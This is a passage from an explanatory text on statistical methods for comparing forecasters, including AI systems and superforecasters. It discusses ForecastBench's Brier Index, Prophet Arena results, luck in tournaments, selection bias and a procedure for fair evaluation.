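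ForecastBench publishes these standings as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting one half gives 50%. On market questions, Dominus reported an index of 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters in August. Their adjusted scores, before adding the average difficulty, were −0.0220 and −0.0173, where negative means better than the market. The gap between them is 0.0047, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012, so these questions provide almost no evidence about which is better.

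Each forecaster saw a market price ten days older than the one used for scoring. Submitting that older price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were worse and none was demonstrably better. Access to a price also accounts for much of the models' scores. The benchmark's own models typically had an index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it.

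The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average difficulty had risen. An index can therefore be compared only with others from the same day. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the index is not proper, although it says this does not affect the ranking. Taking the root after averaging keeps forecasters in the same order as their Brier scores on a single set of questions, but averaging two indexes can change that order. A forecaster who scores 0.01 on one half of the questions and 0.25 on the other has an average index of 70, while one who scores 0.12 on both has a better average Brier score but an index of only 65.

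Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with new entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are sound.

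A tournament run by Metaculus avoids the first problem by comparing people and AI systems on the same recent questions, using points based on the logarithmic score. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a difference of at least 0.26 would occur 93.5% of the time. This implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be several points better. Combining more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

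### What Prophet Arena adds

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and market prices and measures its Brier score, calibration error and betting return. The table covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, so it omits newer models. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Average return on $1 |
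|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | $0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | $0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | $0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | $0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | $0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | $0.805 ± 0.040 |

The models rank differently by Brier score, calibration error and return. The market had the worst calibration error but the second-best Brier score, so it must have discriminated well. Grok 4 came second among the models by Brier score but fourth by return.

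The return comes from betting one dollar on "yes" when the model's probability is above the market price and on "no" when it is below. A forecast of 0.61 against a price of 0.60 leads to the same bet as a forecast of 0.99. The return has the same weakness as accuracy, because it depends only on which side of a threshold each forecast falls. A profit would show that a model uses information missing from the market price, but every model here lost money on average.

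Several of the Brier score intervals overlap, but the models may still differ in quality. Each interval includes variation from hard and easy events, which affects all the models alike. A paired test on the same events could find a difference between GPT-5 and Grok 4, whose intervals overlap.

Models and markets both tend to score better on forecasts made closer to an event's resolution, because more information is available. Yang and colleagues therefore use the market price at the time of each forecast as a reference, and exclude forecasts from the last three hours.

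### Luck in large tournaments

The winner of a large forecasting tournament is often not among the best forecasters, even though a paired test may identify the better of two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. In two-person contests, someone with a typical error of 0.10 beat someone with a typical error of 0.15 about 78% of the time. Among all 300, the winner was most often around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

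The best forecasters lose because they all report nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants make errors that differ from one another's, and a few contestants' errors happen to match the outcomes. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25. Someone who randomly reports 0.4 or 0.6 has an expected score of 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over 100 questions, so she beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. The luckiest of 100 such contestants would score about 0.235.

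The result depends on how accurate the leaders are. When Aldous raised everyone's typical error by 0.05 or more, the more accurate contestants soon became the most likely winners, though less clearly than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction, so they are less likely to win through unusual mistakes.

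However, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. A high rank in several tournaments is much better evidence of skill than first place in one.

### Choosing the best of many combinations

A researcher who tries many combinations on the same test data and picks the best will usually overestimate how good it is. Suppose 100 rules are all exactly as good as the plain average, and the researcher compares each rule with the average on 800 cases. If the paired differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.07, each comparison has a standard error of 0.0025. If the comparisons are independent, the best of the 100 rules will appear to beat the average by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.006. That is more than the gap of 0.005 that a test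 on 800 cases was supposed to detect. Real combinations share members and make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it rarely disappears.

The researcher can correct for the number of comparisons by requiring stronger evidence. With 100 comparisons, a simple correction divides the 5% level by 100, so a difference must reach about 3.5 standard errors instead of two. Detecting a difference of the same size then takes about three times as many cases. It is usually better to choose the winner on one set of cases and measure its score on a separate set.

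### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Before looking at the outcomes, choose the main score and the smallest difference that would matter. If the users' costs are known or the event is rare, the Brier score may not be the right choice.
2. Choose the reference forecasts. For a combination, these should include the base rate, the plain average, and the member that did best on earlier data.
3. Estimate how many independent cases are necessary, using the spread of the differences on earlier data or the limit δ/√n.
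4. Fit all weights and corrections, and choose among the candidate rules, on data separate from the test cases.
5. Score every forecaster on the same cases, with forecasts made at the same time. If some forecasts are missing, decide beforehand how to treat them. ForecastBench, for example, requires 95% of the forecasts and fills the gaps with 0.5.
6. Calculate the paired differences and their standard error, treating related cases as a group. If people will check the results repeatedly, use a test that allows this.
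7. Report the difference with its interval, the number of cases, the base rate and at least one other proper score. If the interval includes differences in both directions, leave the order undecided.
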